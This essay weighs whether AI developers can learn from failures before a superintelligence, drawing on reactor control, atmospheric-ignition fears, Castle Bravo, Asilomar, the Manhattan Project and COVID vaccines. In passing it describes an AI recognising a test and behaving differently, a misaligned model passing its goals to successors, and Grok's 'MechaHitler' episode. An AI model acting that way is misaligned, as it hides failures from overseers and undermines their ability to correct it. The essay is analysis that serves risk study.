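If Yudkowsky's one-try argument is right, people cannot learn from repeated accidents with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares contrast this with nuclear power, where people elsewhere can learn from a plant that explodes. They think even nuclear weapons are easier to manage, because a bomb cannot copy itself, improve itself or plan against its owners, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors to rebuild.

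Airline statistics are not evidence against this objection. No air crash, however bad, could have prevented people from building the next aircraft, so the record contains no example of the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

A better reply is that developers will learn from many smaller failures first. Companies release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and people can see the weaker ones misbehave. In 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and the company corrected it. Developers can also use a model they trust to check a slightly stronger one, and then repeat the step. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) goes further, asserting that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, which would let developers learn from even the worst failure. But the essay also says that AI safety will not be solved on its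 own, so it does not support simply waiting for a solution.

Whether society would survive a failure depends largely on how fast one system could gain power that nobody can take back. Gradual progress makes it less likely that a single new model could overpower everyone. But it offers less protection if a misaligned model helps design its successors, because that model could pass its goals on to them. People might then lose control across several generations of models without any accident that made them stop.

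Failures are also less certain to be visible in AI systems than they were on steamboats. An AI system that recognises a test might behave differently during it, which a weak boiler could not do. Developers would then count few failures and conclude that they had fixed the problem. LeCun's argument depends on failures being visible, but he gives no reason to expect this of the most dangerous ones.

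In other respects, accidents are easier to learn from with AI than they were with steam. Small failures are common and leave the evidence intact. Investigators can run the same model on the same input thousands of times, and a company can send a correction to all its users at once, whereas the Franklin Institute's findings took thirteen years to reach steamboats. But identical copies share the same flaws. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down because its software had produced too large a number. Downer recounts that its identical backup did the same a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up 39 seconds into its first flight.

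Reproducing a failure is also easier than explaining it. A developer may train a model to stop one kind of misbehaviour and leave the cause in place, where it can produce another kind later. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about using AI to help align AI: people have no good way to evaluate the solutions it would offer. (How far researchers can now measure progress is a question about AI alignment in particular.)

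The disagreement is largely about whether the last failure would have the same causes as the earlier ones. As an invented example, suppose that a superintelligence built today would have a 40% chance of failing disastrously, and that three quarters of this risk comes from causes that weaker systems also show. If developers halve the risk from those shared causes in each of five generations, the total falls to about 11%. Further practice cannot bring it below 10%, because that part of the risk comes from causes nobody has encountered yet. LeCun's argument requires the unfamiliar causes to be rare or their effects survivable, while Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires them to be both common and fatal.

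Developers could partly test whether lessons carry over from one model to the next by predicting, before each release, how the new model will fail. Accurate predictions over several generations would be evidence that the lessons do carry over. They would be weaker evidence about the first system able to resist correction, because that ability could bring new kinds of failure.

Engineers have met new causes of failure when they pushed a technology beyond its previous operating range. According to Leveson, high-pressure steam strained boilers more than existing designs could bear. The Comet's cabin had to hold much more pressure than those of earlier airliners. In both cases, people discovered the weakness from machines that had failed, and they still built better ones.

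## Making a technology safe before its first use

Engineers could study a burst boiler or a crashed airliner and build a better one. Some other technologies could do so much harm at their first failure that people tried to make them safe without any accidents to learn from. Physicists did this for the first nuclear reactor and the first atomic bomb, and biologists did it for the first methods of joining DNA from different species. The reactor posed a real hazard, which the physicists learned to control. Some of them had feared that the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, but it could not have done so. The organisms made by joining DNA turned out to be mostly harmless.

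### How late neutrons make a reactor controllable

In a reactor, each fission releases neutrons, and some of them cause further fissions. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, holds steady if it is exactly 1 and grows if it is above 1. To start a reactor, operators have to raise *k* slightly above 1, and the power might then rise too fast for anyone to stop it.

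A reactor's power rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every *l*/(*k* − 1) seconds. Here *l* is the average time between the release of a neutron and the next fission, and *k* is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. In a graphite reactor, a neutron released at the moment of fission takes about 0.001 seconds to cause another fission. If all neutrons were released at that moment, a reactor at *k* = 1.001 would multiply its power by *e* every second, or in theory by about 10²⁶ in a minute.

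But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come late. The fragments of a split nucleus are unstable, and a few of them release a neutron when they decay, on average about 13 seconds after the fission. These few neutrons raise the average time enormously:

*l* ≈ 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

If all the neutrons are averaged together, the power at *k* = 1.001 takes about 85 seconds to grow by a factor of *e*, and about a minute to double. A more accurate calculation, which follows each group of late neutrons separately, shortens the 85 seconds to about one minute. That still leaves plenty of time to push in a rod that absorbs neutrons.

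This protection works only while the reaction needs the late neutrons to keep going, up to a limit of about *k* = 1.0065. At 1.01 the prompt neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves, and the power grows by a factor of *e* about every 0.3 seconds. In 1986 the Chernobyl reactor passed its limit and destroyed itself within seconds.

Physicists found the late neutrons early in 1939, soon after the discovery of fission in December 1938, so they knew what makes a reactor controllable almost four years before they ran one. They measured these neutrons more carefully in Chicago in 1942. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, describes how they bombarded about 48 kilograms of uranium oxide with neutrons, shut off the source and, within half a second, began filming the dials of a neutron counter. After strong bombardments they could follow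 the late neutrons for 13 minutes. They concluded that 1.0% of the neutrons, give or take 0.2 percentage points, came at least a hundredth of a second late.

The designers planned for *k* to stay at or below 1.01 with every control removed, and for each control rod to change it by 0.002. Smyth judged that the delayed neutrons allowed "easy control". The margin was smaller than it appeared, because by the modern figure of 0.65% for the share of neutrons that are delayed, a reactor with all its controls out could have exceeded the limit for such control.

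The late neutrons are a natural feature of uranium fission. Without them, operators would have had to hold *k* about 85 times closer to 1 to get the same time to react. Faster automatic controls might have managed that, but nobody could have known in December 1938 that late neutrons would make a chain reaction so much easier to control. This solution therefore came quickly partly through luck, and forecasters should not expect the same luck with another technology.

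### The first reactor

Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, called a pile, in a squash court under the stands of a Chicago sports field. It held about 400 tons of graphite and 40 tons of uranium and uranium oxide. According to the US Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, it had no radiation shielding and no cooling system.

Fermi's team could approach the danger point without reaching it. Below *k* = 1, each stray neutron starts a chain that dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, which is 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Neutron counts climb steeply as a pile nears the critical size, so its builders can predict when it will get there. The team added graphite and uranium brick by brick, with cadmium rods absorbing neutrons, and by the evening of 1 December 1942 they were convinced that the pile would run if they withdrew the rods.

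The next morning George Weil began to pull out the last rod in steps, while Fermi checked the neutron counts against his calculations. A second rod would drop in automatically if the reaction passed a set level. Norman Hilberry stood ready with an axe to cut the rope that held a third, and three more people waited to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. Before lunch the automatic rod dropped in because someone had set its trigger too low. At 3:25 p.m. the reaction became self-sustaining. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes at about half a watt.

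The pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, at which its power would grow by a factor of *e* roughly every two minutes, or in less than two seconds without delayed neutrons. Even so, the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission called it a "gamble" to run a possibly catastrophic experiment in the middle of a city. Fermi had persuaded his superior, Arthur Compton, that his calculations ruled out an explosion.

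### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Such a gradual approach was not possible with an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, Edward Teller and others were studying whether a fission bomb could set off a fusion bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Teller realized the heat might also fuse nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea, and that the reaction might spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. New calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the air would not burn.

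Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in an August 1946 report, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog, they may not have reasoned in exactly the same way before the first test, in July 1945.

Burning can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The region gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse. Nobody had measured how often this would happen, so the three physicists assumed that two nuclei react practically every time they touch, and that every reaction releases the most energy it could. The region loses energy mainly because its hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air. Even with these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

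The margin shrank as the air got hotter, to less than a factor of three near the top of the range, at more than 100 billion degrees. But no bomb could heat enough air that far. The report considers a ball of air 57 metres in radius, about the smallest that would keep its energy long enough. Heating it would take all the energy from roughly 1,500 tonnes of fissile material, whereas the first bomb split about one kilogram of plutonium. Only about 1% of a real bomb's energy would go into this heating. In a larger fireball, escaping radiation would draw extra energy from the electrons and quench the reaction.

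Exaggerating every uncertain danger can work even with an incomplete theory. The physicists did not need to know how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, because the true rate could hardly be higher than the one they assumed. The argument could still fail if they had left out something important. They acknowledged a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

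### How sure the physicists were

*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the first atomic bomb test, reports that Fermi jokingly took bets hours beforehand on whether the bomb would destroy the world. People rarely joke this way about a danger they take seriously. Yet James Conant, a senior Manhattan Project official, saw how long the flash lasted and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Three months later, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the air. He added that the risk had been greater at the first test because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Nuclear Secrecy Blog suggests that Teller overstated the earlier doubt to make his new certainty seem more impressive.

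In an interview published in 1959, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. That figure is worthless. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds nothing in the 1946 report that could yield it. He asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, who answered through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

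Kent is more troubled that Compton apparently thought such a risk acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

Even when a calculation gives a risk of zero, some risk remains because the calculation may contain a serious mistake. As an invented example, suppose that the argument rules out ignition completely if it is sound, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the air has a 1 in 100 chance of igniting. The total risk is then 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. Independent checking matters so much because it can find such flaws before the technology is used.

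The wartime calculation had no outside review because the project was secret. Ord thinks the project's leaders should have asked a second group to analyse the problem separately, and a "red team" to argue for stopping. The project's history supports his view. For two years the American physicists assumed that a uranium bomb would work with slow neutrons, until British colleagues pointed out that such a bomb would blow itself apart too soon.

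Later work has removed the doubt about ignition. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, as well as a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded yielded about 50 megatons. The physicists of 1942 had discovered a fact about nature and had not needed a safeguard, because the hazard had never existed.

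### Castle Bravo

Ord doubts that the ignition calculation deserved so much trust, because some of the same laboratory's later work went badly wrong. In its Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States tried out a hydrogen bomb design at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of five or six megatons and got fifteen, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium, about 40% lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. The designers expected neutrons to turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and treated lithium-7 as inert. But fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which made more tritium. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

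Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue in *Castle Bravo*, an official history, that the inhabited atolls downwind would have received fallout even at the predicted yield, whereas the usual account blames the unexpectedly high yield for poisoning the islanders. A seven-megaton test later that spring produced a cloud almost as high as Bravo's. At the request of the scientists running the Bravo test, the designers had also calculated an upper limit for the yield that was high enough to include the actual fifteen megatons. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had told aircraft to keep a distance based on an even higher figure, which may have saved their crews.

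A mistake about fallout hurt the islanders. Before the 10.4-megaton Mike test in November 1952, nobody knew how fallout from such a large explosion would behave. The planners evacuated the test atoll and put the people of the nearest inhabited atoll on a ship. They consulted oceanographers about tsunamis, and two researchers studied whether the dust could cool the Earth. After the test, instruments found surprisingly little fallout, apparently because the debris had stayed high in the atmosphere.

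That result and a tighter budget persuaded the planners that they could run the 1954 tests without evacuating the nearby atolls. This time much of the debris fell within hours, and about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) links the accident to worldwide pressure to ban nuclear tests.

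Bravo is weaker evidence against the ignition calculation than Ord suggests. Bravo's predicted yield was a best estimate, which could easily be wrong in either direction, while the ignition report deliberately used worst-case assumptions. The Bravo designers also calculated a pessimistic limit, and the actual yield fell just within it. But they had overlooked a reaction in a fuel they had studied closely, and the remaining doubt in the ignition report was also about something its authors might have overlooked. Small trials meant to make a technology safe can also mislead. The reassuring result of the Mike test led planners to drop a precaution that they needed sixteen months later.

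### The pause in DNA research

Around 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Since *E. coli* lives in the human gut, other scientists feared that the altered bacteria might spread and cause cancer. Berg was annoyed at first, but he consulted colleagues and called off the experiment. In *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, Peterson (2010) explains that many researchers in the new field came from biochemistry and had never learned the routines that microbiologists use to avoid infection.

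In 1973 it suddenly became much easier to join DNA from different species, because researchers had found that one enzyme cuts DNA so that it leaves "sticky ends", which join by themselves. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off three kinds of experiment. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everyone complied, although no law required it and some disagreed.

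Seven months later, scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with its own precautions, and put off a further class they considered too dangerous to do. Some precautions were physical, such as better ventilation and safer laboratory routines, and others were biological. Many laboratories already used a strain of *E. coli* called K12, which most scientists believed could no longer live outside the laboratory, but the participants called for even weaker hosts.

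A weakened host can protect people even after someone makes a mistake. Suppose one bacterium in a million escapes and one in a million of those survives outside. Then only one in a trillion does both. If the host is a thousand times hardier than its makers think, the figure is still one in a billion. According to Grace, the weakened strains turned out to be less crippled than scientists had believed, so this margin was useful.

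In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the Asilomar rules and made them a condition of its grants. Because the NIH funded most of the research, almost every American laboratory had to follow them. Companies followed them voluntarily, often more strictly than universities did. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 2015 they placed few limits on this kind of work.

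### Whether the hazard was solved or small

Grace studied Asilomar to learn whether people can prepare for a risk as novel and speculative as the one from AI. She found that the risk from recombinant DNA was new in some ways, because the organisms were new and scientists could combine genes from species that, as far as anyone knew, could not exchange them naturally. But people already had experience with dangerous microbes, mutant strains (which tended to be weak), and species that humans had carried to new continents. Familiar measures such as gloves and quarantine would probably help, whatever the new organisms did. She concluded that the risk was less novel than the one from AI.

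The danger was about as speculative, though. Scientists had no past cases to estimate a probability from, so they argued from natural selection, imagined scenarios and intuition. A good assessment needed specialists in infectious disease, but few attended the conference. Many participants called the dangers hypothetical, and even those who urged caution did not necessarily think harm was likely. They acted anyway, which is the strongest evidence in Grace's study that scientists can take an unobserved danger seriously. However, this danger came from experiments that people were about to do, and Grace found no sign that the conference prepared for risks fifteen or more years away.

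She judges that the dangers were "close to non-existent", partly because DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, so the experiments were less unusual than they had seemed. The NIH could relax its rules because the hazard was small, and the good safety record is weak evidence of how well the rules would have contained a dangerous organism.

Grace considers what would have happened if the organisms had been dangerous, using an example in which one escapes each month and better precautions halve the rate. The precautions would halve the harm if each escape caused a brief stomach ache, but would delay the end of civilisation by only about a month if a single escape were enough to destroy it. A precaution can therefore be good enough for an ordinary hazard and almost useless for a problem that must be solved on the first try.

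She also doubts that the scientists would have stopped the research for good. Several noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but worried about everyone else's. Robert Pollack, who had first objected to Berg's plan, said he would probably have explained away his concern if his own work had been at stake.

Asilomar and atmospheric ignition are both cases of an early fear that turned out to be groundless. In an estimate of how often solutions arrive in time, Asilomar is therefore not a clear success, and atmospheric ignition does not belong at all. How often early fears prove groundless is also worth knowing, because a hazard that proves small needs no solution. But someone has to investigate each fear first, and in 1974 nobody could have distinguished the DNA scare from a real danger without doing so.

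### Four conditions for getting it right the first time

The scientists in these cases had some mixture of usable theory, safe small-scale tests, few people to persuade, and a willingness to wait. Only the reactor scientists came close to having all four.

Theory was useful when people could use it to predict where the danger began. Fermi could calculate the critical size of his pile, and the ignition report could compare energy gains with losses at temperatures nobody had produced. The biologists had no such theory, so they used precautions that would work against many kinds of microbe. This was a reasonable substitute because the harm would have come through infection, which they understood in outline.

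Small tests are safe only if the danger grows gradually or stays contained. Operators had plenty of warning while the pile was below *k* = 1, and a biologist could study a few bacteria in a sealed room. Nobody could test atmospheric ignition by igniting a small part of the atmosphere and then putting it out, though measurements of nuclear reactions could at least have checked the assumptions. Scale also matters, since even a full-sized explosion like Mike did not reveal how Bravo's fallout would behave.

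Restraint is harder to maintain when more people have to show it, because one exception can be enough to cause harm. If each of ten groups has a 95% chance of observing a moratorium, and they decide independently, all ten will observe it about 60% of the time. With a hundred groups, the chance falls below 1%. Berg's committee was helped by working in a small field that depended largely on one source of money. The atomic physicists had rivals they could not consult. If Teller's first fear had been right, a German bomb could also have ignited the air. Ord reports that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a chain reaction would always remain under control.

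Developers also have to be able to accept a delay. The 1974 moratorium delayed work at a few laboratories by about seven months, and the scientists had other reasons to accept it, including fear of lawsuits and of stricter rules from Congress. The wartime physicists believed that Germany might be ahead. They paused to check whether a bomb would ignite the air, which they could calculate quickly, but did not wait for a remote site before starting the first reactor. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary agreement like Asilomar harder to reach today.

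## What people, money and AI can speed up

When developers will not wait for a safeguard, people can still try to find it sooner by adding workers and money to the search. This helps more when steps can run side by side than when each must wait for an earlier one to finish.

### Why tenfold effort does not give tenfold speed

Suppose 100 people would need ten years to develop a safeguard. Seven of those years go into work that a larger team could share, such as testing hundreds of materials. The other three go into steps that nobody can divide, such as waiting to see whether a coating lasts. With 1,000 people, the shared work takes 0.7 years and the other steps still take three, so the project takes 3.7 years. Ten times as many people make the project only 2.7 times as fast, and no number of people could finish it in less than three years.

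Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. If a share *s* of the original time cannot be divided, and *n* times as many people work on the rest, the project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

| Share of the time that nobody can divide | Speed-up from 10 times the effort | Speed-up from 100 times the effort | Highest possible speed-up |
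|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Real teams usually do worse than this. Newcomers need training, and the people who train them have to stop their own work. A team of 100 contains 4,950 pairs of people who might need to consult each other, and a team of 1,000 contains 499,500. But money sometimes shortens a step that looked fixed. For instance, engineers can age a coating faster in a hot oven if they know that heat has the same effect on it as time.

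Extra money can also pay for several routes to the same goal. Suppose there are three routes, each equally likely to take two, four or six years, and nobody can tell in advance which is quickest. A team that picks one would take four years on average. A team that starts all three and stops when the first succeeds would take about 2.7 years on average. That saves a third of the time but doubles the total cost, because the team pays for all three until one succeeds. Ten such routes would bring the average close to two years but not below it. Trying several routes also makes complete failure less likely. If each has a 30% chance of never working, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail is under 3%.

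Steps that can't start until others finish also change the forecasts from Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty, which adds up person-years without accounting for when the work can be done. His log-uniform model gave a field with 10,000 person-years of past work and 2,000 current workers a 24% chance of success within ten years. Ten times as many workers would raise the chance to 66%. If every remedy needs a five-year trial after its discovery, only the first five years of research count, and the chance falls to 15% with 2,000 workers and 52% with 20,000.

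### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb is the standard example of a crash programme, a large, urgent effort that pursues several routes to one goal at once. The project sought a weapon rather than a safeguard, but its records make it unusually easy to see which parts of the work money sped up and which it did not.

Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb. For the first half-year, the US government did almost nothing. A badly run committee then spent $15 million over three years. British physicists sent it a report on their latest results, but its chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. The British found out why they had received no reply only when the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to ask. In September 1942, Leslie Groves took over the project and it got top priority for supplies.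 It spent about $1.8 billion over the next three years, 120 times as much as in the previous three.

Spending that sum at the committee's rate of $5 million a year would have taken 360 years. Most of the money went into factories. Construction made up about two thirds of the cost, while scientific work, both theoretical and experimental, made up only 8%. In June 1944 the project employed more than 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand.

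Ord divides such work into "insight", the sudden progress that very talented people can make, and "grind", the steady progress that money and ordinary labour produce. By his account, the science was much harder than its small share of the spending suggests. Scientists were cheap to hire but scarce, because radar and other war work needed them too, and no country could have trained many more leading physicists in six years.

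Grind could help so much after 1942 because much of the insight was already there. Physicists knew about fission, chain reactions and plutonium, and they knew how to arrange uranium in graphite so that a reactor would run. The money went mainly into carrying out this approach. The exception was the plutonium bomb. Plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that starts the chain reaction too early unless the pieces come together extremely fast, so the designers had to crush a ball of plutonium with precisely shaped explosives. They had thought of this method before they discovered the problem. Ord doubts that they would have finished it in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. He also suspects that if they had foreseen the problem earlier, they might have given up on plutonium.

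For the uranium bomb, engineers had to separate two chemically identical forms of uranium. They built one huge plant that used electromagnets and another that forced gas through fine barriers, each for roughly a quarter of the project's budget. Very late in the war, they realised that each method worked best at a different level of purity. They linked the plants in a chain, with a third method for the first stage, and output rose greatly. The first uranium bomb and the first plutonium bomb were ready within three days of each other, although the two processes had almost nothing in common. Ord attributes this to a strict timetable and a willingness to pay whatever it took. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

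The project also dropped a method that would have worked, the centrifuge, which spins the gas so that the heavier form of uranium moves outwards. It was the most obvious way to separate uranium, but American, British and Soviet teams all ran into practical trouble and turned to other methods. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes that used existing engineering techniques. These machines were about 50 times as efficient as the wartime methods. In Ord's view, the American and Soviet teams had settled on a basic design too soon and then only adjusted its details. A second team with a different starting design would probably have helped more than extra money for the same teams, which might have gone to further adjustments.

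Other countries lost years to similar mistakes. British and German physicists measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. The Americans later corrected the British, but the Germans never discovered the error and had to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly but considered only a uniform mixture of graphite and uranium, which does not work with natural uranium. They found a better arrangement almost at once after spies reported in 1943 that the British and Americans were building reactors with natural uranium.

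All five major powers in the Second World War tried to develop an atomic bomb, but only one had it by 1945. Citing the Manhattan Project as proof that a big enough effort succeeds leaves out the other four attempts. The American project had far more money than the others, but it also had refugee scientists and British help. Its success also depended on uranium releasing enough neutrons for a chain reaction, which no amount of money could have changed.

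### Eleven months to a COVID-19 vaccine

Chinese researchers released the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had designed a vaccine. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. Moderna began its large final trial on 27 July, as did Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December and the United States followed on 11 December, eleven months after the sequence was released. The fastest vaccine developed before then, against mumps, had taken about four years.

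Companies usually test a vaccine in three phases, each with more people than the last. They finish each phase and study the results before they pay for the next, and they build up production last. This protects their money, because most candidates fail. In 2020 they overlapped these steps. Moderna started its final phase two months after its second, and kept following the second phase's 600 volunteers for a year. Waiting for that follow-up to end would have delayed the vaccine by about a year. Governments ordered or paid for doses that might have turned out to be useless, so Britain could start vaccinating six days after it authorised the Pfizer vaccine.

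Large numbers of volunteers also saved time. A vaccine trial has to continue until enough volunteers have caught the disease, which happens sooner when there are more volunteers or the infection is more common. Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial had more than 43,000 volunteers in the middle of an epidemic. Its final analysis included 170 cases, 162 among people given a placebo and eight among people given the vaccine. With half as many volunteers, it would have taken roughly twice as long to collect those cases.

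Money could not shorten every wait, however. Pfizer gave the two doses of its Covid-19 vaccine three weeks apart, and American regulators wanted at least half the volunteers observed for two months after the second dose. Together these periods take nearly three months, regardless of how many volunteers a trial has.

Moderna could settle its design in two days because most of the research was already done. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells that take it up make the spike protein found on the surface of the virus, and the immune system learns to recognise it. In 1990 researchers showed that mRNA injected into mice makes their cells produce a protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported a chemical change that keeps the mRNA from provoking harmful inflammation. Others developed tiny particles of fat to carry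 RNA into cells, and in 2018 American regulators approved the first drug that used them. Meanwhile, the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 and the MERS outbreak that began in 2012, both caused by related viruses, had led researchers to study spike proteins. In 2017 a group described two small changes that hold the MERS spike in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which makes it a better target for a vaccine. Moderna and Pfizer both used these changes.

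Developing the vaccine took eleven months or thirty years, depending on when one starts counting. Of the four stages from hazard to safety, the search for a remedy was nearly finished before anyone noticed the harm. A forecaster who uses eleven months as the typical time to solve a new problem is measuring how fast people can test and produce something they already know how to design.

Vaccine makers could also draw on methods older than mRNA. The Chinese company Sinopharm made a COVID-19 vaccine by killing the virus with a chemical, as vaccine makers had done for generations, and China conditionally approved it at the end of December 2020. Its reported efficacy was about 79%, compared with 95% for Pfizer's, though the figures come from different trials. So without mRNA vaccines, the world might still have had a vaccine within a year, but probably a weaker one.

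### Whether money can buy a missing discovery

Some sceptics of early safety research argue that extra money does little for a new technology, because a discovery comes when the discoveries it depends on have been made, and not much sooner. Their main evidence is that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which would be unlikely if discoveries depended mostly on individual genius or a particular grant. On this view, more funding for a young field gets more people applying the methods it already has, and funders cannot simply pay for the missing prerequisites because those have prerequisites of their own.

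The history of fission gives this argument some support. According to Ord, only two people, Leo Szilard and Lev Landau, had thought of a neutron chain reaction before fission became known. When the news spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each had the idea within about a week. Ten times as many reactor engineers in 1935 could not have built a reactor, because fission had not yet been discovered.

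But fission fits the argument badly, because everything needed to discover it was available for four years before anyone did. Fermi's team had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, and in the same year the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might be breaking apart. If more people had checked Fermi's chemistry, they might well have discovered fission sooner. The centrifuge was also developed years after its prerequisites were in place. Simultaneous discoveries show that some ideas could already be found when people found them, but they don't reveal how many others could have been found if someone had looked. Such discoveries are also to be expected if effort matters, because two people are more likely to find something at once when many are searching.

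For much of the 1990s, Katalin Karikó could not get grants for her mRNA research, and her university demoted her. More money then might have led to mRNA vaccines some years earlier, but funders had no way of knowing which of many unpromising ideas would matter in 2020.

How much funding helps therefore depends largely on whether people can name what is missing. Once physicists knew that a reactor could make plutonium, money could be spent on building one. When nobody knows what is missing, funders can still pay for broad research and for independent teams with different starting points. This makes a lucky discovery more likely, but the approach is slow and hard to schedule, so it helps less with a problem that must be solved within ten years.

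### What AI systems proved in 2026

Ord treated scientists as the scarce input. AI could ease that shortage, because a company can run as many copies of a model as its computing power allows, and a copy needs no university training. The strongest evidence so far that AI models can do difficult research comes from mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that their joint work took about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Two independent groups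 of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

In a letter excerpted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. He thought of combining two very different methods that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided the search to a similar setting for the full problem. Claude then made dozens of advances that astonished him, and it "far outpaced" him near the end. He does not yet understand every argument in the proof. No other human fully understands it either, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who is quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

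Another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, was solved the same autumn. OpenAI released a solution in September, and on 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger one, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

On 6 October OpenAI also announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that the proof uses many ideas people had toyed with but never put together. Much of the material therefore came from earlier mathematicians.

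### What the proofs do to forecasts from past solution times

Forecasts based on how long past problems took to solve now look unreliable, at least in mathematics. The conjectures that people had resolved by 2020 suggested a half-life of 117 years. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems in 2000, and six were still open in 2025. Two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, were resolved between September and November 2026. At the old rate, the chance of resolving at least two of six problems in a given three months is about 1 in 30,000. This figure overstates the surprise, because those three months were picked afterwards, but the chance of this happening in at least one quarter since 2000 would still be only about 1 in 300.

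Forecasters who watched AI closely also underestimated how fast it would progress. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035, although OpenAI had already announced its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Keating had never thought he would see even that weaker hypothesis proved in his lifetime.

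The hundreds of problems that AI has helped to solve since September may be a biased sample of famous problems, because AI systems may have solved the ones that happened to suit them. This is a fair worry for most of these problems, but it applies much less to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a test.

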